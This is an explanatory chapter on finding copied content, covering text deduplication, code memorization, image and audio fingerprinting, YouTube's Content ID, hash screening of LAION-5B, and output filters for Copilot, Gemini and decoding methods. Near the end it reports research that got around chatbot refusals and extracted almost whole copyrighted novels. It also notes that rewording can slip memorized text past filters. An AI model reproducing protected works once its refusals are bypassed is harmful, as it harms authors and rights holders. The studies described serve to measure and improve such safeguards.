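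For problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site, the nearest passage in the corpus was a semantic duplicate only 28% of the time. When the judge checked the 100 nearest passages in each training dataset, it found at least one duplicate for 76% of the problems. The team expects that checking more passages would find more duplicates. In a sample that people had labelled, the judge missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which the training example covered only part of the problem or a more general version of it.

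No cut-off on the similarity score could have replaced the judge. Almost none of the lowest-scoring pairs in the sample were duplicates, while above 0.8 the share was between 60% and 85%. A cut-off of 0.8 would therefore let in many false matches and still miss the duplicates below it. The text-based methods did far worse, and none on its own removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates the team had confirmed.

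The underlying problem, which Deguchi and colleagues describe as coarseness, is that embedding search tends to return passages on the same topic. A search for the bridge report would probably find the reworded version, but it might rank a report about a different cracked bridge just as high.

### Semantic deduplication

Developers also use embeddings to compare a corpus with itself. *ManufactuBERT* (2025), a paper on a language model for manufacturing, describes SemDeDup, a method from 2023. A program embeds every document, sorts the vectors into clusters, and compares the pairs within each cluster. When two documents are closer than a chosen distance, it removes one. SemDeDup and MinHash together removed about 80% of the documents in the manufacturing corpus and left 4.5 million.

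*Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) applied the same idea to video, with 10,000 clusters, and removed about 30% of the data. If the clusters are equal in size, this reduces the number of comparisons by a factor of 10,000. The program compares items only within a cluster, so it can miss similar pairs that fall in different clusters, as happened with Olmo 3's separate shards. It should miss fewer pairs than it would with random shards, because clustering tends to keep similar items together.

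*CuraWeb* (2026) extends semantic deduplication to a billion documents. Some of its clusters contained up to hundreds of thousands of documents, of which as many as 99.96% were duplicates. The paper criticises the usual practice of discarding any document whose similarity to another passes a fixed value such as 0.95, having found that this would throw away useful technical pages. Its own method adds up penalty scores instead of discarding a document because of a single match.

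*ManufactuBERT* used a distance threshold of 0.15, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.85. Thresholds aren't comparable across embedding models, because each model spreads its scores differently. Two developers using different models could both remove "all semantic duplicates above 0.9" from the same corpus and be left with different documents.

### Translations and paraphrases

A translation shares almost no words with the original, so no method based on shared strings will find it. Embeddings can find it if the embedding model's training data included both languages. Researchers have used Faiss to collect pairs of sentences in different languages from very large web corpora, and then trained translation systems on those pairs.

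Whether a translation should count as a match depends on the purpose. An author whose novel appears in an unauthorised translation would surely count it, while a developer who wants a multilingual model may want to keep both versions. The answer may also depend on the model. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) compared how training on a document would change a model with how training on its translation would. The two changes were more alike in larger and more capable models, so a pair of texts that is useful variety for a small model may be mostly repetition for a large one. The paper also found that near-duplicates in meaning become more common as a corpus grows, even after ordinary deduplication.

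When a paraphrase is in the same language as the original, how well a search finds the source depends on how many of the original words remain. Yoneda and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to rewrite 400 sentences from a set of 10,000 web documents to avoid plagiarism, then tried to identify the source of each. Counting exact matches of four consecutive words found the right document 65.5% of the time, compared with 84.3% for SoftMatcha 2 and 82.8% for BM25, a keyword score that ignores word order.

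So even a rewrite meant to hide copying often leaves enough of the original wording to identify its source. But choosing among 10,000 documents is easier than choosing among billions. In a corpus of a trillion tokens, most four-word runs that survive a rewrite also occur in many unrelated documents, and the accuracy of all these methods would probably fall.

### Code that does the same thing

Code allows a stricter test of meaning than prose, because a computer can run two programs and compare the results. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) used this kind of test to look for training code that a model reproduces in a different form.

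They took functions from the training data of four open models, choosing those with logic that an owner might want to protect. Each model received the opening line of a function and some of the code before it, and wrote the rest. A coding agent then devised ten test inputs and ran both the original and the model's version. The team counted a function as functionally memorized if three conditions held:

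- The two versions behaved identically on at least 80% of the inputs.
- Their text overlapped too little for an ordinary check to notice, with a score below 0.75 on BLEU, a standard measure of shared n-grams.
- A reference model, usually an earlier version that had not yet trained on this data, failed to write a function that behaved the same way.

The last condition is meant to exclude functions that a capable model would write anyway. It does so imperfectly because the later version was also better at programming in general.

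Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions met all three conditions. In one case, the original contained fixed values for particular cities. The model reproduced the same logic in completely restructured code, with a BLEU score of only 0.26, while the reference model wrote something unrelated. The rate of near-verbatim copying was between 0.3% and 1.0%, so in many of these datasets a check of the text alone would miss at least as many cases as it found. For the largest model, text matching missed 92.2% of the functions that the execution test flagged. Two-thirds of the functions that text matching did flag shared wording with the original but behaved differently.

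Running the code took two to five minutes per function, depending on the programming language, and gave no clear result for about 10% of them. This is feasible for a sample of 5,000, but each test compares only one known function with one output. Searching a corpus this way is not feasible, because comparing a single output with a billion functions would take 3,800 years of machine time at two minutes each.

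Meeus and colleagues therefore tried less demanding substitutes. The best was a language model that judged whether two functions were equivalent. It found 68% of the true matches while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Text measures found 26% to 29% at the same error rate, and embeddings did worse than the language model. A 1% error rate is high for a search. In their comparison dataset, about 2% of the functions were true matches, so roughly two in five of the judge's flags would be false. In a search of a billion functions, it would wrongly flag 10 million. Such a judge is useful only after another method has reduced the corpus to a short list, and any match missing from that list is lost.

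The 80% threshold is also a choice, and Meeus and colleagues think there is probably no single correct threshold. A function that agrees with the original on half its inputs may still reveal a trade secret, and two programmers who solve a common problem independently may write functions that agree on every input.

The Python functions that the largest model reproduced in behaviour but not in text had an average of 83 semantic near-duplicates in the training data, but less than one textual near-duplicate. Functions it did not reproduce had an average of 14 semantic near-duplicates. Meeus and colleagues suggest semantic deduplication as a remedy, since MinHash would leave nearly all of these variants in place, but they did not train a model on semantically deduplicated code to test this.

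## Fingerprinting images, music and video

Companies have matched pictures, songs and videos against lists of known works for almost twenty years, often under pressure from regulators, courts or record labels. They have dealt with problems that tests on text corpora leave out, such as users who disguise their copies and people who claim works they don't own.

Ordinary hashes are of limited use here because saving a photograph at slightly lower quality changes its bytes and therefore its whole hash. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, distinguishes these cryptographic hashes, which identify exact copies, from perceptual hashes, which can show that two images or videos are very similar.

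### How a perceptual hash works

One of the simplest perceptual hashes, the difference hash, records where a picture gets darker from left to right. A program computes it in three steps:

1. It converts the picture to shades of grey and shrinks it to 9 pixels wide and 8 pixels high, which removes fine detail.
2. In each row, it compares every pixel with its right-hand neighbour, and writes 1 if the left one is brighter and 0 if it is not. Nine pixels give eight comparisons.
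3. It joins the results from the eight rows into a 64-bit code.

To compare two pictures, the program counts the bits in which their codes differ.

Suppose the pixels in one row have brightness values of 52, 60, 61, 90, 88, 70, 71, 40 and 35. Writing 1 where a pixel is brighter than the one to its right, and 0 otherwise, gives 00011011. Recompressing the picture might change the values to 51, 61, 60, 91, 88, 71, 70, 41 and 34, which give 01011111. Two bits have changed, both where neighbouring pixels were almost equally bright. Brightening every pixel by the same amount would change no bits.

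Mirroring the picture changes the row to 00100111, which differs from the original in four of eight bits, about as many as an unrelated picture would. A program can catch mirrored copies by also looking up the hash of the flipped picture, but someone has to anticipate each such alteration, and each one adds a lookup.

The program also needs a limit on how many bits may differ, which is hard to choose when the list is long. If the hashes of unrelated pictures were random, two 64-bit codes would differ in 10 bits or fewer about once in 100 million comparisons. Against a list of 16 million images, about one unrelated picture in seven would then match something. A limit of 5 bits reduces this to about 7 in a million but misses more altered copies. Longer codes make random matches rarer. With PDQ, a 256-bit open-source hash from Meta, they are negligible at the suggested limit of 31 differing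 bits. But the hashes of real pictures are not random, and two portraits against a white wall may have similar codes.

### Fingerprinting a recording

Recognising a song is harder in one respect, because a clip may start anywhere in the recording and have people talking over it. Avery Wang of the song-recognition service Shazam published a solution in 2003:

1. A program cuts the recording into short overlapping slices and measures the strength of each frequency in each slice. The result is a spectrogram, a map of the sound with time along one axis and frequency along the other.
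2. It keeps only the peaks, which are points louder than everything near them. Noise and compression mostly affect the quieter parts.
3. It pairs each peak with several others that follow shortly after it. The two frequencies and the time between them make a hash of about 30 bits.
4. It stores every hash in an index, together with the recording it came from and the time at which it occurred.
5. To identify a clip, it looks up the clip's hashes and subtracts the time of each hash in the clip from its time in the recording. If the clip comes from that recording, many of the differences are the same.

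For example, hashes at 2.0, 3.5 and 6.1 seconds into a clip might match hashes at 62.0, 63.5 and 66.1 seconds into a song. Each pair is 60 seconds apart, so the clip probably starts one minute into the song.

The times matter because a single matching hash cannot identify a recording in a large library. By a rough calculation, 80 million three-minute recordings with 50 hashes per second would produce 720 billion hashes, and the index would take up about 5.8 terabytes at 8 bytes per entry. A 30-bit hash has only about a billion possible values, so each value would occur in about 670 places. But a ten-second clip has 500 hashes. Even if noise destroyed half the peaks, a quarter of the pairs would survive, and 125 matches would agree on the same recording and starting point. If the hash values were evenly spread, chance matches would rarely agree even twice. Marone and Van Durme's filter for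 text applies a similar test when it joins hits that lie exactly one window apart.

Playing a song faster changes both the frequencies and the gaps between peaks, so this basic method fails. It also fails on cover versions, which have the same melody but different peaks. Commercial systems add methods for such cases. According to Google (2018), YouTube's system can recognise mirrored video, sped-up or slowed-down audio, and melodies in cover versions.

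### Content ID

YouTube launched its Content ID system in 2007. A rights holder delivers a reference file of a work, with ownership details, and chooses whether to block matching videos, track how many people watch them, or collect their advertising revenue. YouTube computes fingerprints from the reference file and compares uploaded videos with them.

The table shows the most recent public figures, which come from different years. Google gave the library size and investment in 2018, and YouTube published the number of uploads in 2025. The share of automatic claims comes from YouTube's transparency report for the second half of 2023. The other figures come from its report for 2025, as summarised in TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*.

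| Measure | Figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Reference files | More than 80 million | 2018 |
| Videos uploaded | More than 20 million a day | 2025 |
| Claims | 2,502,941,368 | 2025 |
| Claims made automatically | 99.63% | July to December 2023 |
| Claims disputed | 0.51% | 2025 |
| Disputes resolved for the uploader | 67.42% | 2025 |
| Rights holders using the system | 4,454 | 2025 |
| Investment | More than $100 million | Up to 2018 |

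Comparing each day's uploads with every reference file would take 1.6 × 10¹⁵ comparisons, or about 19 billion a second, even if the library had not grown since 2018. An index makes this unnecessary, as it does for text. Content ID also costs little compared with the revenue it generates. YouTube says it has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on Content ID and two simpler copyright tools combined, while TorrentFreak reports that Content ID had earned rights holders more than $12 billion in advertising revenue by the end of 2024.

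A text library with the same number of works would be manageable. Eighty million books of 100,000 words each would come to about 48 terabytes, and Xu and colleagues have already indexed 83 terabytes. Owners supply YouTube with reference files, but developers of language models mostly lack such a supply. California's AB 412 would not have required owners to provide copies of their works.

Nobody has published Content ID's recall. TechSpot's *YouTube hosts thousands of pirated films and TV shows* describes unauthorised uploads with a combined 250 million-plus views, including a copy of Disney's *Lilo & Stitch* that over 200,000 people watched soon after the film's release in May 2025. Content ID may have detected some of the films that stayed online, because owners choose to earn money from more than 90% of the videos they claim. But Disney would have had little reason to leave up a film still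 in cinemas. YouTube replied that Content ID had flagged 2.2 billion videos in a year, but that figure doesn't show how many it missed.

YouTube says that Content ID must find altered copies but not "inaccurately sweep in similar works". Setting the bit limit for picture hashes involves the same compromise. Owners can manually claim some of the videos that the software does not match. In the second half of 2023, uploaders disputed 0.97% of manual claims and 0.42% of automatic ones. Manual claims probably include more of the difficult cases, because the software did not match those videos.

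### Wrong claims from correct matches

The best-documented errors come from the reference files. YouTube describes a case in which a news channel delivered a broadcast that contained NASA's public-domain footage of a Mars rover. The system then made claims against other channels that had used the footage, including NASA's own. The matches were correct, but the news channel did not own the footage. Similarly, a talk show may deliver an episode containing a film clip, which then matches the studio's own upload of the film. Google also mentions a musician whose white noise matched other white noise, and a German professor who received claims on recordings whose copyright had expired.

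One bad reference file can affect thousands of videos, so YouTube gives only about 7,600 rights holders access to Content ID. Anyone can request removals through YouTube's public web form, and in 2025 the company judged more than 6% of those requests to be likely false claims of ownership. A text filter that accepted works from any author would therefore need a way to check who owned them. A filter that accepted works only from large publishers would avoid much of the abuse but leave out most authors, which would justify Marcus's doubt about lesser-known works.

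Uploaders disputed 12.8 million claims in 2025 and won about two-thirds of the disputes, so about 8.7 million claims were withdrawn, or 0.35% of the 2.5 billion total. This is a poor estimate of the error rate because the rights holder who made the claim decides first whether to withdraw it, and the uploader wins if the rights holder does not reply within 30 days. Some of the withdrawn claims may therefore have been valid. If the rights holder rejects the dispute, the uploader can appeal, and the rights holder must then either give up the claim or file a legal request to remove the video. An uploader who contests that request gets the video back unless the rights holder goes to court. Only 10,698 claims reached this last stage in 2025, and fewer than 1% of those led to a lawsuit, so courts considered at most about a hundred claims.

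The number of wrong claims could also be much higher than 8.7 million, because many uploaders never dispute a claim. Dergacheva and Katzenbach (2023), in *We Learn Through Mistakes*, interviewed social media creators. Most of them censored themselves, avoided certain material or changed their work before posting it, partly because they feared copyright penalties and could not use the appeal processes.

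The independent evidence also suggests that the matching itself works fairly well. In *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert tested Content ID by uploading several thousand private videos. They describe the technology as advanced, in contrast to the institutional arrangements around it.

### Quotation, parody and error rates

A correct match can also be a lawful use. A critic may show part of a film to review it, and a comedian may use a song to mock it. The fingerprints match whether or not the use is lawful. YouTube says it cannot decide who owns a work or whether an uploader has a licence, so it leaves those questions to the two parties.

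Content ID lets owners set rules based on how much of a work appears in a video, or what share of the video it makes up. These rules protect some quotations, and a text filter could similarly allow 30 copied words and block 300. But length alone cannot distinguish a review that quotes 100 words of a novel from an answer that reproduces an entire 100-word poem. YouTube's figures do not break down disputes by reason, so it is unclear how many of the wrong claims concern quotation or parody.

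The U.S. Copyright Office consulted technology companies, rights holders and the public on such tools in 2022. According to TorrentFreak's *U.S. Copyright Office Finds ‘Deep Disagreement’ on Anti-Piracy Measures*, most participants agreed that no automated takedown process could be error-free, but disagreed about what error rate was acceptable. Opponents warned that filters would block fair use and other lawful speech. Rights holders accepted that this could happen, but replied that these concerns do not arise when someone uploads a complete copy.

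The Office reported "deep disagreement" on a related matter, proposals for new laws and regulations on technical measures. It recommended voluntary cooperation and small changes to existing law. According to its letter, many participants also thought technology could not yet reliably identify fair use, works in the public domain or even licensed uses. Better fingerprints would not settle these questions, because the answers depend on contracts, dates and context outside the file.

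### Lists of known abuse images

Context matters much less for images of child sexual abuse, which are illegal whatever the uploader's purpose. A platform that matches an upload to a verified image therefore has most of the information it needs.

The lists come from organisations that are legally allowed to examine reported images, including the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P). Their analysts confirm what an image shows and add its hash to a list. A platform computes the hash of each upload, checks it against the list and reports any match. The list contains only hashes, so the platform doesn't have to receive the original images.

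The European Commission reviewed reports from Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and X for 2021 and 2022. These companies found known images mostly with MD5, an ordinary 128-bit hash that matches exact copies, and PhotoDNA, a perceptual hash that Microsoft developed with Dartmouth College in 2009. Google's CSAI Match finds known videos.

In May 2026, Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) also recommended hash matching for intimate images shared without consent. A match is less conclusive for these images, because the same picture may be lawful if the person in it agreed to its publication, and a victim's report may be the only evidence that they did not. Ofcom's *Draft guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* tells companies to decide how many matches people should review according to how far they can trust the results. It lists unverified hashes and settings that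 favour recall as examples of what affects this trust.

### The screening of LAION-5B

Hash lists can also screen training data. LAION-5B is a public dataset of 5.8 billion image links with captions, which the German non-profit LAION drew from Common Crawl. Developers trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on parts of it. Anyone who wants the images has to download them from the original websites.

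Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched the LAION dataset for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) at the Stanford Internet Observatory, and explained the procedure to Hendrix (2023) in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. Thiel started with the images that LAION's own classifier had rated most likely to be unsafe and sent their addresses to Microsoft's PhotoDNA service, which fetched and checked the pictures. C3P then examined the matches where possible. To find more candidates, Thiel looked for images whose embeddings were close to those of the confirmed ones, which produced hundreds of thousands more addresses to check. Thiel also used a classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn to look for abuse images that were on no list, and finally compared the exact hashes in the dataset with a list from NCMEC.

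404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that the study found 3,226 suspected items, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008. The search was not exhaustive. The PhotoDNA service accepted about five queries a second by default, so checking all 5.8 billion links would have taken about 37 years. The service's rate limit caused this delay, since computing a perceptual hash takes a small fraction of a second. About 30% of the links Thiel checked were dead, although the pictures might still have been online when developers trained their models. Thiel guessed that the true number was two to five times what the study had found.

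LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. In early 2023 it had computed exact hashes of the images, to guard against people replacing the pictures behind the links. To clean the dataset, it compared those hashes, and hashes of the links themselves, with 14 million hashes from C3P, 2.2 million from the IWF and 3,114 from Thiel (LAION, 2024). LAION did not have to open any suspected links, and the comparison took little computing, since 16.2 million 128-bit hashes take up only about 260 megabytes.

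LAION removed 2,236 links. It calls this an upper bound on the number of links to material known to its partners, because many of the links were probably dead. But exact hashes miss resized and recompressed copies, so the true number could be higher. LAION's figures show that the lists from C3P and the IWF produced at most 1,147 of the matches, so Thiel's much shorter list must have supplied at least 1,089 that the other two missed. These were presumably altered copies of listed images, or images on neither list.

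To catch material that wasn't on the hash lists, LAION removed links to images if its classifier gave them an unsafe score above 0.95 and their captions contained suspicious words. It used a high threshold because nearly all the images that matched a hash had scored above 0.99. This removed about 65 million links, or roughly 29,000 for each link that matched a hash.

Removing millions of other links also hid the 2,236 that led to abuse images. Thiel had warned that publishing a corrected dataset would reveal which links were missing, giving readers a directory of abuse images. A company that removed stolen passwords or bomb-making instructions from a public text corpus would have the same problem.

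Thiel told Hendrix that LAION could have filtered out all the known images while building the dataset if it had consulted a child-safety organisation. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* recommends such checks for future datasets, either with PhotoDNA or by partnering with a child-safety organisation. Checking early would also have avoided the dead links, because the pictures were still online when LAION collected them.

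### Music generators

Companies that generate music have started to use fingerprinting to check users' uploads and to make generated tracks recognisable. Suno, which turns written prompts into songs, also lets users upload recordings to build on, and checks these with technology from Audible Magic, a content-recognition company. Udio, a competitor, announced in April 2025 that it would build Audible Magic's fingerprinting into its generator. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Udio and Audible Magic team up to tackle rights management*, this lets streaming services and distributors recognise tracks that came from Udio. Audible Magic says the partnership also covers checks for infringement.

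Recognising Udio's own tracks should be fairly easy, because Udio can fingerprint each one as it is generated. The reference list therefore includes every track made since the system started. A developer of language models could fingerprint its model's outputs in the same way and later confirm whether a given text came from the model, unless someone had reworded it.

Fingerprinting can also screen training data. Water & Music's *How music AI content and copyright detection actually works* reports that the developers of the music generator Stable Audio used Audible Magic to remove copyrighted music from datasets such as Freesound, a collection of sounds uploaded by users. This screening would have missed a user's own song if it wasn't registered with Audible Magic.

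Checking generated songs for copying is the hardest of these tasks. A fingerprint made from spectral peaks identifies a particular recording, and a generated song is a new recording even if it has the melody and words of an old one. Universal Music Group and Sony Music have therefore said they will use a system from SoundPatrol that compares learned embeddings. Two songs in the same style may also have similar embeddings even if neither copies the other, which is the same weakness that embedding search has for text.

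None of these companies has published recall or false-positive rates for its checks on generated music. Universal's settlement with Udio relies on restricting distribution as well as on matching. The two companies agreed to build a new platform for remixing licensed music, and users will not be able to download songs from it or send them to other streaming services. If a check misses a copied melody, the song will therefore stay on the platform.

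## Checking outputs while a model is in use

GitHub Copilot, which suggests the next lines of a program as a programmer types, checks its suggestions against public code while the user waits. According to GitHub's documentation, a filter searches an index of all public repositories on GitHub.com for the suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in total.

Copilot lets the programmer or their employer decide what happens to a match. It can discard the suggestion, or show it with links to the matching files and any licence it found for them. On YouTube, Content ID lets the owner of the work decide what happens to a match.

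When GitHub announced the links, it described searching an index of billions of files within a limit of 10 to 20 milliseconds, which is too short for a user to notice. GitHub has not published its algorithm, but Gurioli and colleagues called classical fingerprinting impractical for that many files.

The index leaves out private repositories and code published outside GitHub. GitHub refreshes it every few months, so it also lacks the newest code. In the editor, Copilot provides the links only for suggestions the programmer accepts, and it does not check suggestions the programmer has altered. Matches typically occur in less than 1% of suggestions.

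### GitHub's experiment in 2021

The filter grew out of an internal trial in 2021, when GitHub studied how often Copilot's suggestions to nearly 300 employees reproduced its training data. The study covered 453,780 suggestions of Python code. A program counted every word, bracket and punctuation mark as a "word" and ignored spaces and line breaks. It kept each suggestion that shared at least 60 consecutive "words", or about six lines, with the training code.

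This left 473 suggestions, about one in a thousand. A GitHub engineer removed repeats of the same case and sorted the remaining 185 by hand. He or she found that 144 were long repetitive strings, standard lists such as the prime numbers, or the usual way of doing a common task. The other 41 were recitations in the ordinary sense, about one for every ten weeks in which an employee used Copilot.

All 41 recited passages occurred in at least ten files of public code, and 35 of them in more than a hundred. The experiment therefore found no recited passage that existed in only one place, the case that might worry an owner most. Copilot mostly recited code at the start of a file, where it had little context.

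### Gemini's recitation stop

When one of Google's Gemini models stops generating text, developers receive a reason, which can be "RECITATION". Google's *Troubleshooting guide* says only that the output "may resemble certain data", while Google Cloud's reference page describes such a response as "flagged for unauthorized citations". Neither page states how long a match must be to trigger the flag or describes the text against which outputs are compared.

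Google's coding tools name the source instead. According to Google's *How Gemini Code Assist works*, the assistant provides a citation when it quotes at length from a web page or open-source code. If several pages contain the same text, Google tries to link to a popular one (*Generative Code Assistance*), so the linked page may not be the original.

The stops also affect people who are not copying anyone else's work. In *finishReason*, a post on Google's developer forum, Daniel describes a legal assistant that summarises contracts, leases and court reports its users upload. Gemini repeatedly cut off the assistant's answers, with a message that the text might resemble copyrighted works. Another forum post, *Encountering the finishReason*, describes the same problem with a tool that digitises documents its developer has permission to use.

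Two complaints are too few to show how common the problem is, but they resemble the Content ID claims against NASA's own footage. Standard lease wording appears all over the web, so the match may be correct even though nobody has infringed copyright. Google could avoid some of these stops by ignoring any match that also occurs in the user's prompt, since the user already has that text.

OpenAI's filter is harder to study from outside. *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs* (2024) inferred from slow and interrupted responses that OpenAI was blocking word-for-word copies of certain New York Times articles. It suggested that the filter combined suffix arrays with a Bloom filter, but responses can be slow for many reasons, so this mechanism is a guess. The evidence that the filter was selective is better, because some Times articles were not blocked.

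### Vetoing one token at a time

Blocking a whole answer leaves the user with nothing. Asking the model to try again may not help either, because a model that has memorized a passage strongly favours it. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, proposed a method that intervenes earlier, called memorization-free decoding. A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and choosing one. The method adds a check to each choice:

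1. The model proposes a token.
2. A program joins the token to the nine before it and looks up this 10-gram in a Bloom filter of the training data.
3. If the 10-gram is in the filter, the program sets the token's probability to zero, and the model has to choose another.
4. If the 10-gram is absent, the token stays and the model moves on to the next.

Suppose the model has memorized the bridge sentence, and each word is one token. It writes "The bridge closed on Monday after engineers found a" without interruption, because nine words cannot complete a 10-gram. When it picks "crack" as the next word, the program finds the 10-gram in the training data and blocks the word, so the model writes "fault" instead. It can then finish with "in the north tower", because every 10-gram ending in one of those words contains "fault" and so does not occur in the training data.

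Ippolito and colleagues tested the method on GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on the Pile. They used a Bloom filter because they thought it infeasible to keep terabytes of training data in fast storage. Infini-gram has since shown that a system can search a 10-terabyte index on ordinary disks in about 20 milliseconds. That would still be slow for checking every token, so the filter remains the better choice here.

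The filter includes only 10-grams that occur at least ten times in the Pile, since models mostly memorize repeated text. This restriction reduced its size from 40.5 gigabytes to 1.6. One processor core made 10,000 lookups in 49.8 milliseconds.

Given the openings of 30,000 passages from the Pile, the largest model continued more than 12,000 of them word for word. With the filter, it continued only four word for word. All four occurred fewer than ten times in the Pile, so the filter did not contain them.

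The filter had a false-positive rate of about 1%. A false positive only makes the model choose a different token, which would happen four or five times in an answer of 458 tokens. The same rate would be far too high for a filter that blocked whole answers. Correct matches can do more damage. The filter contained 3% of the 10-grams in a set of reference summaries of US bills, including part of the title "Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act of 1974", so a model using the filter would have to get that law's name wrong. Ippolito and colleagues suggest leaving legal documents out of the filter or using longer n-grams.

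### The near-copies that remain

The bridge sentence also shows the method's weakness. Changing one word in 14 was enough to pass the filter, but a reader would still call the result a copy. Ippolito and colleagues found many such near-copies, which their models sometimes produced without being asked to, as did the 2022 version of Copilot with its filter on. People could also deliberately get memorized text past the filter by having the model reword or restyle it.

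*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an exact comparison misses. The researchers gave models the beginning of a training passage and calculated the probability that the model would continue it exactly or nearly so. They found that 1.42% of Wikipedia passages could be extracted word for word from OLMo 2 32B, and 2.57% when near-copies were also counted. In an example from *The Great Gatsby*, an older model wrote the exact continuation 14% of the time and one of two near-copies another 21% of the time, so blocking only the exact version would have stopped less than half of these copies.

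A filter can't store every near-copy of a passage, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion versions that differ from it in at most two tokens. Shorter windows would catch more near-copies but also match more ordinary writing.

### Finding quotations and rewriting them

BloomScrub, from Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*, lets the model finish its answer before making any changes:

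1. A program looks up every run of 25 characters in the answer in a Bloom filter of protected works, ignoring differences in case, spacing and punctuation.
2. It joins hits that start at consecutive characters. Three such hits, for example, make a quotation of 27 characters.
3. If the longest quotation reaches a chosen limit, it sends the answer to a language model with a list of the quotations to reword.
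4. It checks the new version and repeats the rewriting if necessary, up to a fixed number of times.
5. If a long quotation still remains, the system can refuse to answer.

The filter is a version of Marone and Van Durme's that stores every window instead of only non-overlapping ones, so it catches every quotation of 25 characters or more, wherever it starts.

To test the system under difficult conditions, Zhang and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the news articles it was not supposed to copy. They then gave it the first 200 tokens of each article to continue. The table shows the share of responses with a quotation of more than 100 characters.

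| Safeguard | 28,000 New York Times articles | 10,000 CNN and Daily Mail articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 22.7% |
| Instruction not to copy | 20.0% | 19.1% |
| Memorization-free decoding | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| BloomScrub | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| BloomScrub with refusals | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The instruction had almost no effect, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for a filter separate from the model. Memorization-free decoding did well by this measure but left quotations of more than 50 characters in 33% of the responses about Times articles, compared with 11% for BloomScrub. Many of the remaining quotations were hard to reword because they contained long names, such as a church's 62-character name.

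After rewriting, answers to factual questions were about as accurate as before, but continuations of CNN and Daily Mail articles got lower ratings for freedom from invented facts. The average rating, given by another language model, fell from 2.9 to 2.5 out of 5. The user also has to wait for the complete answer and any rewrites before seeing the first word, whereas memorization-free decoding can show each word as the model writes it.

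BloomScrub suits a list of protected works better than the whole web. Storing every 25-character window of a petabyte of text would take up to 1.8 petabytes at an error rate of one in a thousand. BloomScrub's guarantee also covers only long quotations from works in the filter. Zhang and colleagues leave paraphrase as an open problem.

### Three billion responses a day

To estimate how much computing it would take to check every answer from a very large chatbot, suppose that it gives 3 billion responses a day, or about 35,000 a second, and that each has 458 tokens, the average in OLMoTrace's tests. Suppose also that traffic is steady and the check makes one lookup per token.

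| Method | Time per response | Checks running at once |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoTrace | 4.46 seconds | 155,000 |
| Index with one disk read per lookup, as in SoftMatcha 2 | 0.16 seconds | 5,400 |
| Bloom filter in memory | 0.0023 seconds | 80 |

The second row is based on 0.34 milliseconds per lookup. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of exact searches finished within that time. The average was lower, but searching a larger corpus would take somewhat longer. The third row is based on the speed that Ippolito and colleagues measured, but a filter too large for one machine's memory would be slower. Daily peaks in traffic might double the number of machines needed.

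Checking one response with OLMoTrace keeps a machine's disks fully busy, so the method in the first row would need 155,000 machines with 40 terabytes of disk each. At the storage price estimated earlier, the disks alone would cost about $500 million a month. The second method needs 16 million disk reads a second, so 200 machines would be enough if each can perform 80,000, as OLMoTrace's can. The third needs only 80 processor cores, plus enough memory to hold the filter.

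Checking every response for exact matches is therefore feasible with a suitable index. A company with this much traffic already runs far more than 200 machines to generate the responses.

### A million false alarms

These responses would require about 1.4 trillion lookups a day. With a false-positive rate of one in a million, a Bloom filter would raise about 1.4 million false alarms a day. If the service blocked output on every alarm, these errors would disrupt one answer in every 2,200.

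A second check in an exact index removes these errors. At 20 milliseconds per lookup, one machine could check 1.4 million alarms in less than eight hours. Doubling the size of the filter would also reduce the false alarms, to about one a day, but only the index can show where the text came from.

Correct matches are a bigger problem, because many of them are probably not recitations. heise's news report *Autocomplete* mentions an ETH Zurich study in which up to 15% of major chatbots' output matched existing text on the internet. Much of this must be stock phrases and common knowledge. GitHub expected only about 17% of the matches from its 2021 filter to be recitations, even with a threshold of 60 words.

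If 1% of the chatbot's responses contained a confirmed match, that would be 30 million responses a day. Reading them at one minute each would take more than 60,000 people working eight-hour days. The service would therefore have to act on nearly all of them automatically, using rules about the match's length, rarity and source. Those rules, rather than the search, would determine how often the service interrupted a harmless answer.

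### Whole books from chatbots

Two studies in 2026 tested how well commercial models' safeguards worked. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to extract 13 books from four models in August and September 2025. They counted a passage only if it was nearly word-for-word and at least 100 words long. The table shows their results for the first Harry Potter novel.

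| Model | Share of the book | Longest passage | Safeguards encountered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | Refused at first |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | Recitation stops in early runs |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | None |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | Refused at first, and again after chapter one |

Ahmed and colleagues had to get around refusals to extract book text from Claude and GPT-4.1, but not from Gemini and Grok. Claude reproduced more than 94% of four books, two of them still in copyright in the United States. These were the worst cases, and most experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. All the models failed to continue a novel published after their training, so they probably did not reproduce the long passages by chance.

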